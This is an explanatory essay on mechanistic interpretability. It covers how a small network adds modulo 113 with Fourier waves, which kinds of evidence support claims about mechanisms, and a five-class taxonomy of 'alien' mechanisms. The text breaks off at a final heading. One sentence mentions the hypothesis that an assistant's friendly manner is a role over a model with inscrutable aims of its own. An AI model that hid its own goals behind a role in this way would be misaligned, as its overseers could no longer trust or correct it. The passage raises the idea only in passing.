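# Alien to people or only unfamiliar: how to classify unusual mechanisms in neural networks

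## What a mechanism in a trained network is, and what shows that it is there

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network and try to work out the steps of its computation. They have found some methods that no ordinary person would use for the same task. The standard example is a small network that adds numbers on a clock face by turning each number into an angle. People sometimes call such methods alien.

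Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody writes the method that a network uses. Engineers choose the design, the data and the training procedure, and the method comes out of the training. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown, not built. A mechanism here means the steps that a trained network's weights and activations carry out to turn its input into its output. Weights, activations and a few other terms are easiest to explain with a real case.

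### A small network and its parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a network small enough that its whole computation can be followed. The network's task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In the paper's main experiment p was 113, so inputs and answers ran from 0 to 112.

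Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's position and a 0 everywhere else. In this format 5 is no closer to 6 than to 80. The first set of weights, the embedding, replaces each one-hot vector with its own list of 128 numbers. These lists are random before training, so any order they show afterward comes from training.

The network receives three items in a row, a, b and an equals sign, and produces its answer at the position of the equals sign. Information about a and b therefore has to move there. Attention moves it by computing a share for each position and adding up the information from all positions in proportion to their shares. The result passes to a layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of what it receives and passes the sum on if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A last set of weights turns the neurons'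 values into 113 output scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The values computed inside the network along the way, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training is over.

Training starts from random weights. The network produces logits for a set of example pairs, and a formula called the loss measures how far they fall short of the right answers. A loss of zero means full confidence in the right answer every time, and an even spread over all 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. Calculus then gives the direction to nudge each weight to lower the loss a little, and the cycle repeats. Nanda and colleagues ran 40,000 rounds on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. They also applied weight decay, a steady pull on all weights towards zero. The network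 soon got the training pairs right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 rounds, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

### Function, procedure and implementation

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for systems that process information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models, but hours on a clock face are enough to illustrate the levels.

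Marr's computational level concerns the function, meaning which output belongs to which input and why. On a twelve-hour clock, adding 5 to 9 gives 2. His algorithmic level concerns the procedure. A child may start at 9 and count on five hours. An adult is more likely to add the numbers, get 14 and subtract 12, and someone with a printed table of all 144 cases could look the answer up. The implementation level concerns the material that carries out the procedure. The child can do the same counting on fingers or by moving the hand of a real clock.

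Counting, subtracting and looking up give the same answer for every pair of hours. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which method a person used, which is why psychologists, as Ku and colleagues note, use reaction times and patterns of error. Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, can also be done in more than one way. The standard method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* recounts how Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that gives the same product with seven multiplications and some extra additions.

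A single network can even change from one procedure to another while its answers stay the same. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorised its training pairs. Between about round 1,400 and round 9,400 of training, a general method, now called the Clock algorithm, gradually replaced the memorised answers. The loss stayed flat during this period on both training pairs and unseen pairs, so someone watching only the outputs would have missed the change. Nanda and colleagues tracked it by deleting the general method's components from the logits at each stage and measuring how much worse the network then did on its training pairs.

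In people, the implementation is the hard part to observe, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know essentially everything about a network's implementation. They can read each weight exactly, rerun any computation and alter any value along the way, but they don't know what procedure the network follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two standards for an explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate results also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A claim about a mechanism has to meet the second, stricter standard. For example, "subtract 12 if the sum is too large" perfectly describes the outputs of a clock-adding network, but it may not describe anything inside the network.

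The border between procedure and implementation, however, is partly a matter of choice. A team at MIT found networks that add using the Pizza algorithm instead of the previously discovered Clock algorithm, and counted it as a second procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) counts both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. The paper compares them to versions of breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connected points by visiting all the near ones before the far ones. One programmer may write it with a linked list and another with a queue, but both are writing breadth-first search. So we can't say whether two networks share a mechanism, or whether a mechanism is new, until we fix the level of detail.

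### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is a visible pattern in the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the trained embedding, six of the 56 possible frequencies accounted for nearly all of it. Random weights would have spread across all 56, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. But a network doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its weights. Only five of the six frequencies seemed to play a significant part later in the network.

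Another kind of evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding more. Later layers may never use the information, and the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property.

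A linear probe can find a distinction that the network doesn't use. Before training, the addition network's embedding consists of 113 random lists of 128 numbers. These lists are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, so a linear probe can divide them in any way, such as odd from even or primes from the rest. The untrained network uses neither distinction. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a control, in which a second probe is trained on randomly assigned labels and the first is judged only by how much it outperforms the second. A probe's failure also proves little, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for that probe to extract.

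Researchers can measure how well a formula fits a network's values by calculating the fraction of variance explained. They add up the squared differences between the actual values and the formula's predictions, divide by the sum of the squared differences between the actual values and their average, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect formula scores 100 per cent, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, a sum of five waves explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. That is impressive because the formula had only five adjustable coefficients to fit some 1.4 million values, and almost any formula will fit if it has enough adjustable parts. However, a network could produce the same outputs in more than one way, so a good fit to them doesn't establish how the network computes them.

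The remaining 5 per cent did not help the network on unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's values, the loss on those pairs fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Results this clean are unusual. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, the part of a network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in that behaviour.

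Ablation is stronger evidence because it interferes with the network. Researchers remove a part, or overwrite its activations with zeros, averages or values from another input, and see how the output changes. The part was necessary if the behaviour gets worse, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when they overwrite everything else. In the addition network, removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving every answer equal probability.

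Ablation, too, supports only limited conclusions, whether or not it harms performance. A drop in performance shows that something important was removed, but removal is seldom precise and may take out other information as well. If nothing changes, the network may still have been using the part, because it can hold the same information in two places or reach the answer by a second path. Barez and colleagues make this point about attempts to erase a single property from the activations, and it applies to ablation generally.

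### Whether the evidence picks out one procedure

The interchange intervention is a more exacting test. Researchers propose a procedure and state which activations hold each of its intermediate results. They then copy those activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check that the output changes as the procedure predicts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that even a perfect score does not settle which procedure the network uses. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for each of the two mixed cases separately. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate procedures on the network, and both passed perfectly,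 each in more than one location.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong candidate has few chances to fail, and the difficulty may be milder for a task with thousands of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network does have a single ideal explanation. Their claim and the XOR result could both be right, if that explanation exists and present tests are too weak to single it out. A researcher who reports an exotic procedure has therefore shown that it passes the tests, but a plainer one that nobody tried might have passed them too.

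### Mechanisms and outputs

All of this evidence concerns what happens inside a network, whereas news about machines that discover mathematics is usually about their output. A clear example is AlphaTensor, which DeepMind presented in 2022. It treats finding a way to multiply matrices as a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. At each move the network picks a simple array to subtract, and the game ends when only zeros remain. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so a shorter game gives a more efficient method. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for two rounds of Strassen's method.

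That recipe was new mathematics, and anyone can check it. But it is only a list of moves, with no information about how the weights came to favour one move over another. Mathematicians did not need that information to build on AlphaTensor's results. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started a conventional search from its 96-step recipe for 5-by-5 matrices in the same arithmetic and reduced it to 95 steps within seconds. Similarly, readers of a proof that a language model writes may find a new idea in it and verify every line without learning how the model computed it.

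The addition network is the opposite case, because its outputs are sums that a schoolchild can do and only its mechanism is surprising. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* says that for most people, Fourier transforms are a very weird way to add hours on a clock. Nanda replied in the same article that for something made of linear algebra "it actually makes a lot of sense to do it like this". The weirdness may therefore depend on how far the method is from the observer's habits, and an engineer who works with Fourier transforms every day would find it less weird. A method that people call alien may be beyond human mathematics, or even human understanding, or it may only be unfamiliar to the person who examined the network. The answer may differ from one mechanism to another, so sorting them takes a finer scale than alien or not, with five classes that range from procedures everyone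 knows to notions nobody could learn.

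## Standard mathematics that few people use: the Fourier method for modular addition

Every step of the Clock algorithm is in textbooks, although people call the algorithm alien. Schools teach the trigonometry, and engineering students learn the Fourier transform.

### From numbers to angles and back

The Clock algorithm places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 around a circle. It turns a number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and 2π is a full turn. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times counting from 0 to p goes round the circle. The angles for a + b and a + b − p differ by k full turns, so both numbers land on the same point, and the algorithm needs no separate step to take the remainder.

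The network stores the position of each point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), rather than the angle itself. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted in August 2022, explains why computing these sines and cosines is easy. The embedding has a separate list of values for each number, and training can set those values to anything, so the network only has to store p points of a wave, as a printed table of cosines does.

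Two identities then give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

In this step the network has to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. It does so in the attention layer and the neurons. Finally it compares the sum with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

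The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on a or b, so they can be stored in the last set of weights, and the comparison is only a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If p is prime, that happens only when c is the remainder of a + b divided by p.

For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and the second gives about 0.78, which together are the coordinates of the number 1. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, which is rather close. Adding the scores from a second frequency widens the gap.

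| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1 and 2 added | k = 1, 2 and 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

Numbers that are neighbours on the circle for one frequency are further apart on the circle for another, so a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores worse at the next. The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency. With two frequencies, its total is 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answer totals 0.40.

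The extra frequencies matter much more when p is large. When p is 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, so a little noise could put it ahead. The network of Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, scores about 2.6.

### The evidence for each step

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. As the previous section described, a sum of the five waves cos(w(a + b − c)) can replace its logits without harming its performance. The case for the Clock algorithm also depends on the intermediate steps.

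The last step is the easiest to check. Nanda and colleagues combined all the weights between the neurons and the logits into one matrix. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. Each wave is paired with a direction in the neurons' activations, and projecting the activations onto that direction gives one number. According to the algorithm, these ten numbers should be multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and that formula explained 93.2 to 98.2 per cent of their variance. At frequency 14, for example, the number for the cosine was roughly 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb), which is close to the equal coefficients that the identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires.

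The individual neurons fit less neatly. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, with at most two multiplied together in any term, explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Keeping only the parts of the formula that depend on a + b at the five frequencies lowered the loss by 77 per cent.

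The ablations in the previous section are also consistent with the network using the Clock algorithm. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's answers worse, and keeping only those five improved them. If the Clock algorithm were only a rough description of some other method, forcing the network to follow it more strictly should have made the answers worse. The parts outside the formula seem to be mostly noise. Some of the network is still unexplained, and Nanda wrote in a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

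The method also appears in recurrent networks, which have no attention. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a single list of numbers, its hidden state, after each item. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one on addition modulo 113. The trained network used six frequencies, none of them among the five above. Its last hidden state contained cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) with a relative error of less than 2 per cent.

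Rangamani also removed frequencies from the last set of weights. Removing any one of the six left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. Accuracy fell to 87.3 per cent with three removed, 28.3 per cent with four, 6.2 per cent with five and 0.885 per cent, the rate of random guessing, with all six. Nanda and colleagues found that a single removal harmed the transformer, but they measured loss, which rises as soon as the correct answer's lead shrinks. Rangamani measured accuracy, which stays the same until another answer overtakes the correct one.

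*Assign and Add* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that learned a compositional arithmetic task with variables. Across all pairs of numbers, the inputs to one of the model's neurons almost perfectly match a wave of frequency 11 that Andrey Gromov derived on paper in 2023.

### Addition as a convolution

The network receives two one-hot vectors, so describing its input as two numbers is misleading. It has to produce another vector, with its highest value in the position of the answer. The Fourier method is much less strange for a task in this form.

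Write 1ₐ for the function that is 1 at position a and 0 everywhere else. The network has to turn 1ₐ and 1_b into 1_(a+b). A standard operation called convolution does exactly that. The convolution of two functions f and g is

(f ∗ g)(t) = Σₛ f(t − s)·g(s)

where s runs over all p positions and the subtraction wraps round. If f is 1ₐ and g is 1_b, a term is nonzero only when s = b and t − s = a. The result is therefore 1 at t = a + b and 0 elsewhere, so 1ₐ ∗ 1_b = 1_(a+b).

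People carry out a convolution when they multiply long numbers by hand, even if they don't know the word. The number 1,000 is a 1 followed by three zeros, so its digits are a one-hot encoding of 3. In the same way, 100,000 encodes 5, and the product of the two numbers, 100,000,000, encodes 8. In general, the digits of a product, before any carrying, are the convolution of the two numbers' lists of digits, which is why a well-known fast method for multiplying very long numbers applies a Fourier transform to the digits.

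The Fourier transform of a function f gives one value for each frequency k:

F(k) = Σₜ f(t)·e^(−2πikt/p)

Here e^(iθ) is shorthand for the point on the circle at angle θ, with the cosine as its real part and the sine as its imaginary part. The transform of 1ₐ has only one nonzero term, e^(−2πika/p), which is the Clock algorithm's point for a, reflected in the horizontal axis. If G is the transform of g, the convolution theorem states that

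transform of (f ∗ g) at k = F(k)·G(k)

Computed directly, a convolution takes p² multiplications, and every position of one list meets every position of the other. After the transform it takes p multiplications, one per frequency, and the frequencies never mix. For the two one-hot vectors this gives

e^(−2πika/p) · e^(−2πikb/p) = e^(−2πik(a+b)/p)

The real and imaginary parts of this equation are the two angle-addition identities. Transforming back gives the value at each possible answer c:

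1_(a+b)(c) = (1/p)·[1 + 2·Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)]

with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2. The sum on the right is the Clock algorithm's total score with every frequency included. In the example with p = 7, the correct answer's total of 3 becomes (1 + 6)/7 = 1, and the −0.5 of every wrong answer becomes (1 − 1)/7 = 0. So with all its frequencies the Clock algorithm produces the one-hot vector of the sum exactly, and with a few of them it produces an approximation that still peaks in the right place.

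The Fourier basis is the only one that simplifies every convolution in this way. Convolving a list with 1_b moves each entry b places round the circle. The matrix that moves every entry by one place has p different eigenvalues, so there is only one set of p patterns, up to scale, that it only multiplies by constants. These patterns are the Fourier waves. Every convolution is a weighted sum of moves round the circle, so the same waves simplify all of them. Changing to the wave basis is a matrix multiplication, which the embedding can absorb without extra computation.

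### Margin maximisation

The convolution argument shows that the Fourier method is simple for something made of matrix multiplications, but it doesn't show that training leads to it. Other methods would also get every answer right. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that for one kind of network, the Fourier solution scores higher than all the others on a measure that training tends to increase.

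The measure is the margin, which for a given pair of inputs is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit. The margin of the whole network is the smallest margin over all pairs. Scaling up the weights can enlarge it, so Morwani and colleagues fixed the total size of the weights and looked for the largest margin within that limit. They relied on an earlier theorem that if training minimises the loss plus a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the solution approaches this maximum.

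Their network has one hidden layer. Each neuron looks up a value u(a) for the first number and v(b) for the second, adds them, squares the sum and passes it on with a weight w(c) for each answer. The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons and all p² pairs, and it measures the size of the weights by an unusual norm. Under those conditions the largest margin is √(2/27) / (√p·(p − 1)), and every network that reaches it has neurons of the form

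u(a) = λ·cos(2πka/p + α), v(b) = λ·cos(2πkb/p + β), w(c) = λ·cos(2πkc/p + α + β)

Each neuron has its own frequency k, scale λ and shifts α and β, and across the network every frequency appears at least once.

The proof reduces a neuron's average contribution to the margin to a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of the neuron's strengths in u, v and w at that frequency, but the limit applies to the squares of the strengths. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of about 2.83. The two products add up to only 71 per cent of the original, so a neuron contributes more to the margin by concentrating on one frequency.

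Morwani and colleagues also constructed a set of weights that gets every answer right without concentrating on a few frequencies, though with a lower margin, so the task alone doesn't require a network to use Fourier waves. When they trained networks under the theorem's conditions, nearly all of each neuron's strength ended up at one frequency. With ReLU neurons (the kind in the transformer) and an ordinary penalty on the weights, the share was around 90 per cent. The theorem's result therefore seems to hold approximately even outside its assumptions.

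Margin maximisation also predicts too many frequencies. When p is 113, a network with the largest margin uses all 56, whereas the transformer used five and Rangamani's recurrent networks used between six and eight in different runs. Rangamani points out that most of the theory has this problem. So margin maximisation gives a good reason for the waves, but it doesn't explain why so few are enough for a trained network.

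### How training finds the waves

A theorem about the best solution also explains little about how training reaches it. In 2025, *Alternating Gradient Flows* still called it an open problem to explain precisely how Fourier features emerge. It made a start on the problem by predicting that a two-layer network should learn frequencies one after another. In its test, p was 20 and each number was encoded by a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in steps, and its neurons formed groups by frequency.

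In February 2026, He, Wang and colleagues gave a more complete account in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers modulo 23. After training, each neuron's weights formed a cosine wave of one frequency, and the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

Random starting weights contain every frequency in small amounts. In each neuron, a frequency has one shift, or phase, in the input weights and another in the output weights. The neuron works well when the output phase is twice the input phase, because adding a and b also adds their two phases. He and colleagues proved that the frequencies within a neuron compete. The one that starts strongest and closest to this alignment grows fastest, and its growth speeds up until the others are negligible. They compare this to a lottery, with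 the starting weights as the tickets. The proof assumes small starting weights and works mainly with neurons that square their input.

That assumption is less artificial than it looks. The angle-addition identities need products, which a squaring neuron supplies through (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². A ReLU neuron only sets negative values to zero, but its output is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and |x| is a valley-shaped curve similar to x². To find out which half the network used, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x² or x⁴, but dropped to 4.1 per cent with x and 3.6 per cent with x³, about what guessing among 23 answers would give. The network uses the |x| half, and the contributions of the x half cancel out across neurons.

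No single neuron adds correctly. He and colleagues worked out that each one produces the wanted wave, cos(w(a + b − c)), mixed with other waves that depend on the neuron's own phase. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly round the circle, so these other waves cancel when the network adds up all the neurons. One imperfection is left over, a factor that depends on a − b:

cos²(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½·cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2b − c))

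The last two terms produce false peaks at 2a and 2b, which would be 6 and 3 for 3 + 5 modulo 7. These peaks are half as high as the true one, so the network still answers correctly. The Pizza algorithm has such a factor but the pure Clock algorithm does not, so networks that use the same Fourier waves may still combine them differently.

The lottery doesn't explain the small number of frequencies either. If each of the transformer's 512 neurons had drawn its frequency independently, each of the 56 possible frequencies would have had about nine neurons. However, all the neurons read from one shared embedding, where weight decay penalizes every additional frequency. That may be why only a few remain, but neither theorem covers such a network.

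*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the weights of a ReLU network are set by hand to waves with random phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the network gets wider. This shows that the waves suffice, but not that training produces them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same concentration on single frequencies in a broader family of addition tasks, such as adding one pair of numbers modulo 3 and another modulo 5 at the same time.

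Researchers had asked whether a single ReLU neuron, trained on its own without weight decay, must always end up with a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) reports that it need not. For every prime p from 5 upwards, some random starting weights lead the neuron to switch off for all inputs, and others lead it to memorise one entry of the addition table. In both cases its weights can end up spread equally over all frequencies. This doesn't conflict with Morwani and colleagues' theorem, because that theorem needs at least 4(p − 1) neurons and a single neuron can't learn the whole table. Memana concludes that training often produces single-frequency structure but doesn't force it.

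*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) tracks training with the Fourier fraction, the share of the neurons' variation that depends only on a + b. Fourier waves of the sum score 100 per cent, but so would a set of neurons that each respond to one particular sum, like entries in a lookup table, because such functions can be written as combinations of waves. A high Fourier fraction therefore confirms that a network has worked out the sum, but only the weights or activations of individual neurons can show that it did so with waves.

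### Hindsight and ordinary addition

The convolution argument appeared about ten months after the post by Nanda and Lieberum. Some of its first readers were unimpressed by the timing, because a method can seem obvious once someone has found it. They would have been more convinced if the same reasoning had predicted the algorithm before anyone examined the network's internals.

One reply was that mathematicians often begin by explaining what they have already observed, and make predictions only once they have the right concepts. That is fair, but it doesn't show whether this method was predictable. A more direct reply was Nanda's report that another researcher he knew had roughly predicted the algorithm. Someone also reportedly came up with it independently when asked how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer. The two reports may concern the same person, and both are second-hand,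 so it is hard to judge how close the prediction came. But they do suggest that a specialist can arrive at the Fourier method without seeing the weights, by thinking about the tools available to the network.

Later findings offer a little more support. When Rangamani examined his recurrent network, the Clock algorithm was already a specific hypothesis that the results could have contradicted, and they supported it. But he was looking for a method that someone else had found, which is much easier than deriving it from the task. The theorems on margins and competing frequencies also came after the algorithm was discovered.

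The other objection concerns ordinary addition, without a remainder. That is also a convolution of one-hot vectors, so the argument seems to predict Fourier waves there too. There is some evidence that small networks instead learn an embedding that turns each one-hot vector back into a magnitude, so that they can add the magnitudes. The similarity between the two tasks makes the objection stronger. Ordinary addition is the same as addition modulo any number larger than the largest sum, so the convolution argument should give the same prediction for both.

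A network can do ordinary addition by storing each number as its magnitude and adding the two to get s = a + b. It can then give each possible answer c the score 2cs − c², which equals s² − (s − c)² and is therefore highest when c = s. This takes less computation than the Fourier method because the network never multiplies anything that depends on a by anything that depends on b. The method fails for addition modulo 113 because 112 and 0 are then neighbours, and no arrangement on a straight line can place every number next to both of its neighbours.

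The argument that the Fourier method is the natural choice therefore depends on the wrap-around as well as the convolution. Even this may be too simple, because researchers have found Fourier features in large language models doing ordinary arithmetic, which doesn't wrap around. The argument explains why the method suits a network that adds on a circle, but we can't use it alone to predict which method a network will learn for another kind of addition. In his later review, Nanda still described the algorithm as "unexpected".

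## Alien to whom: five classes of mechanism

Whether a method counts as alien depends on who is looking at it and on what "alien" means. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of the word.

When Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls advanced AI an "alien mind", he is talking about capability. Such systems come from a process unlike biological thought, and they surpass people in some respects and differ from them in others. Other writers use the word for goals. On one hypothesis, the friendly assistant is a role, and the language model underneath has aims of its own that people might find inscrutable. A research idea can also count as alien because nobody was likely to think of it, even though people in the field can follow it once somebody writes it down. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in a stronger case, where a model uses a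 distinction that people have no adequate concept for.

We can infer little about a system's mechanism from its capability or goals. A pocket calculator is far faster than any accountant, but it adds by carrying digits much as a schoolchild does, and a system with very strange goals could pursue them by ordinary arithmetic. The classes below therefore concern only the procedures that networks carry out and the concepts that people need to describe them. They combine distinctions that other authors drew for other purposes, and are not an established taxonomy.

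| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyday method | A procedure that ordinary people knowingly use | Adding 5 hours to 9 o'clock by counting on |
| 2. Specialist method | A procedure that is standard in mathematics but that ordinary people do not use | The Clock algorithm, with its sines, cosines and several frequencies |
| 3. New procedure | A procedure that is absent from the literature but has a short statement in existing concepts | The Pizza algorithm when researchers reported it in 2023 |
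| 4. New concept | A notion missing from existing mathematics and language that people could learn, and without which a mechanism has no short description | Hypothetical: a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, where "broken expectation" is only a rough description |
| 5. Alien concept | A notion that a network uses and that people could not come to understand, even with help | Hypothetical: one scale that relates a look of surprise, a harmonic progression, the indentation of computer code and the scent of a rose, and that no explanation makes clear |

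*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the Pizza algorithm "previously undescribed, less intuitive, but comprehensible", which is close to a definition of a new procedure. The two hypothetical examples adapt thought experiments by Pierucci and colleagues, who use one term, xeno-representation, for both. In their notation, M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, H is the part of M that people can relate to concepts available to them, and X is the rest. X includes both notions that people have not formed yet and notions that they never could. If people learn a new concept, H grows and X shrinks, even though the model has not changed. The table separates the two cases because mathematicians could develop a missing concept, while a notion beyond human understanding would limit what interpretability can achieve.

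A concept isn't new just because a language has no word for it. Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, where English has only *blue*. But "light blue" conveys nearly the same distinction, so an English speaker could describe a network that used the Russian boundary without needing a new concept. An unfamiliar combination of concepts doesn't necessarily require a new one either. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a mermaid, which nobody has seen but everyone understands because its parts are familiar.

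### Two questions in one scale

The classes depend on two separate criteria, who uses the method and what language it takes to state it, so they don't form a single scale. Everyday methods, specialist methods and new procedures can all be stated in existing language and differ only in how many people know them. The language needed to state a method separates a new procedure from a new concept or an alien one. A new procedure can become a specialist method through publication and teaching alone, whereas somebody has to form a new concept first.

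The two questions also allow for a method that people use but cannot state, which has no row in the table. For example, people recognise a friend's face or catch a ball using some procedure that hardly anyone could write down. The word "knowingly" in the definition of an everyday method excludes such cases. Whether it should is a harder question, because brains may also use some of the mathematics found in trained networks.

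### New to a person, a field or everyone

Creativity researchers have long asked who already has an idea. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) calls a surprising and valuable idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is psychologically creative because it is new to her, but it isn't historically creative because Shakespeare had it first.

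The addition network is similar. Its training data contained only sums, but it learned a method based on textbook trigonometry. The trigonometry's presence in textbooks doesn't show that the network copied the method, nor is the method new to mathematics just because the training data contained no textbooks.

Boden also separates exploring a style of thinking from changing it. She compares a style of thinking to a country with a road map. A driver who leaves the motorway may find a village that is new to her but was already on the map. Other ideas are impossible until someone changes the style itself, which Boden compares to re-routing the motorway. The lecture slide *Creativity identified with transformation* quotes her test, which is that the rules that generate familiar ideas can also generate a merely novel idea but not a genuinely original one. A new procedure is like the village, and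 a new concept requires a change to the map. The parallel is imperfect because Boden's maps belong to particular people and communities, so an idea can transform a pupil's thinking and still lie well within the teacher's.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to measure what is new to a community. They call a research direction alien if it makes sense given the existing literature but no current group of researchers is well placed to propose it. They described the methods in each of 16,068 papers on large language models as a combination of ideas from a list of 273. One model learned which ideas tend to occur together in a paper and scored combinations for coherence. Another learned which ideas tend to belong to the same researcher and scored combinations for availability by estimating how close each was to the past work of 39,791 authors. They then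 ranked all 3.4 million combinations of three ideas to find those with high coherence and low availability.

A combination counts as available only if several authors are close to it, because otherwise one researcher who publishes on everything could make any idea look available. Similarly, one engineer who adds hours with a Fourier transform does not make it an everyday method. The score also depends on which authors are in the collection, so an idea that is unavailable to them could be common in another field.

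An idea can stop being alien in this sense within a year. Artiles and colleagues repeated the exercise using only data from before 2025, then checked which combinations appeared in papers published in 2025. The top-ranked combinations, less than 1 per cent of the total, appeared at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly novel combinations, the figure was 3.24 times chance when the ranking gave weight to low availability. All of these combinations are made of existing ideas, so the alien space of science contains no alien concepts as the table defines them.

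### Clock faces and the Clock algorithm

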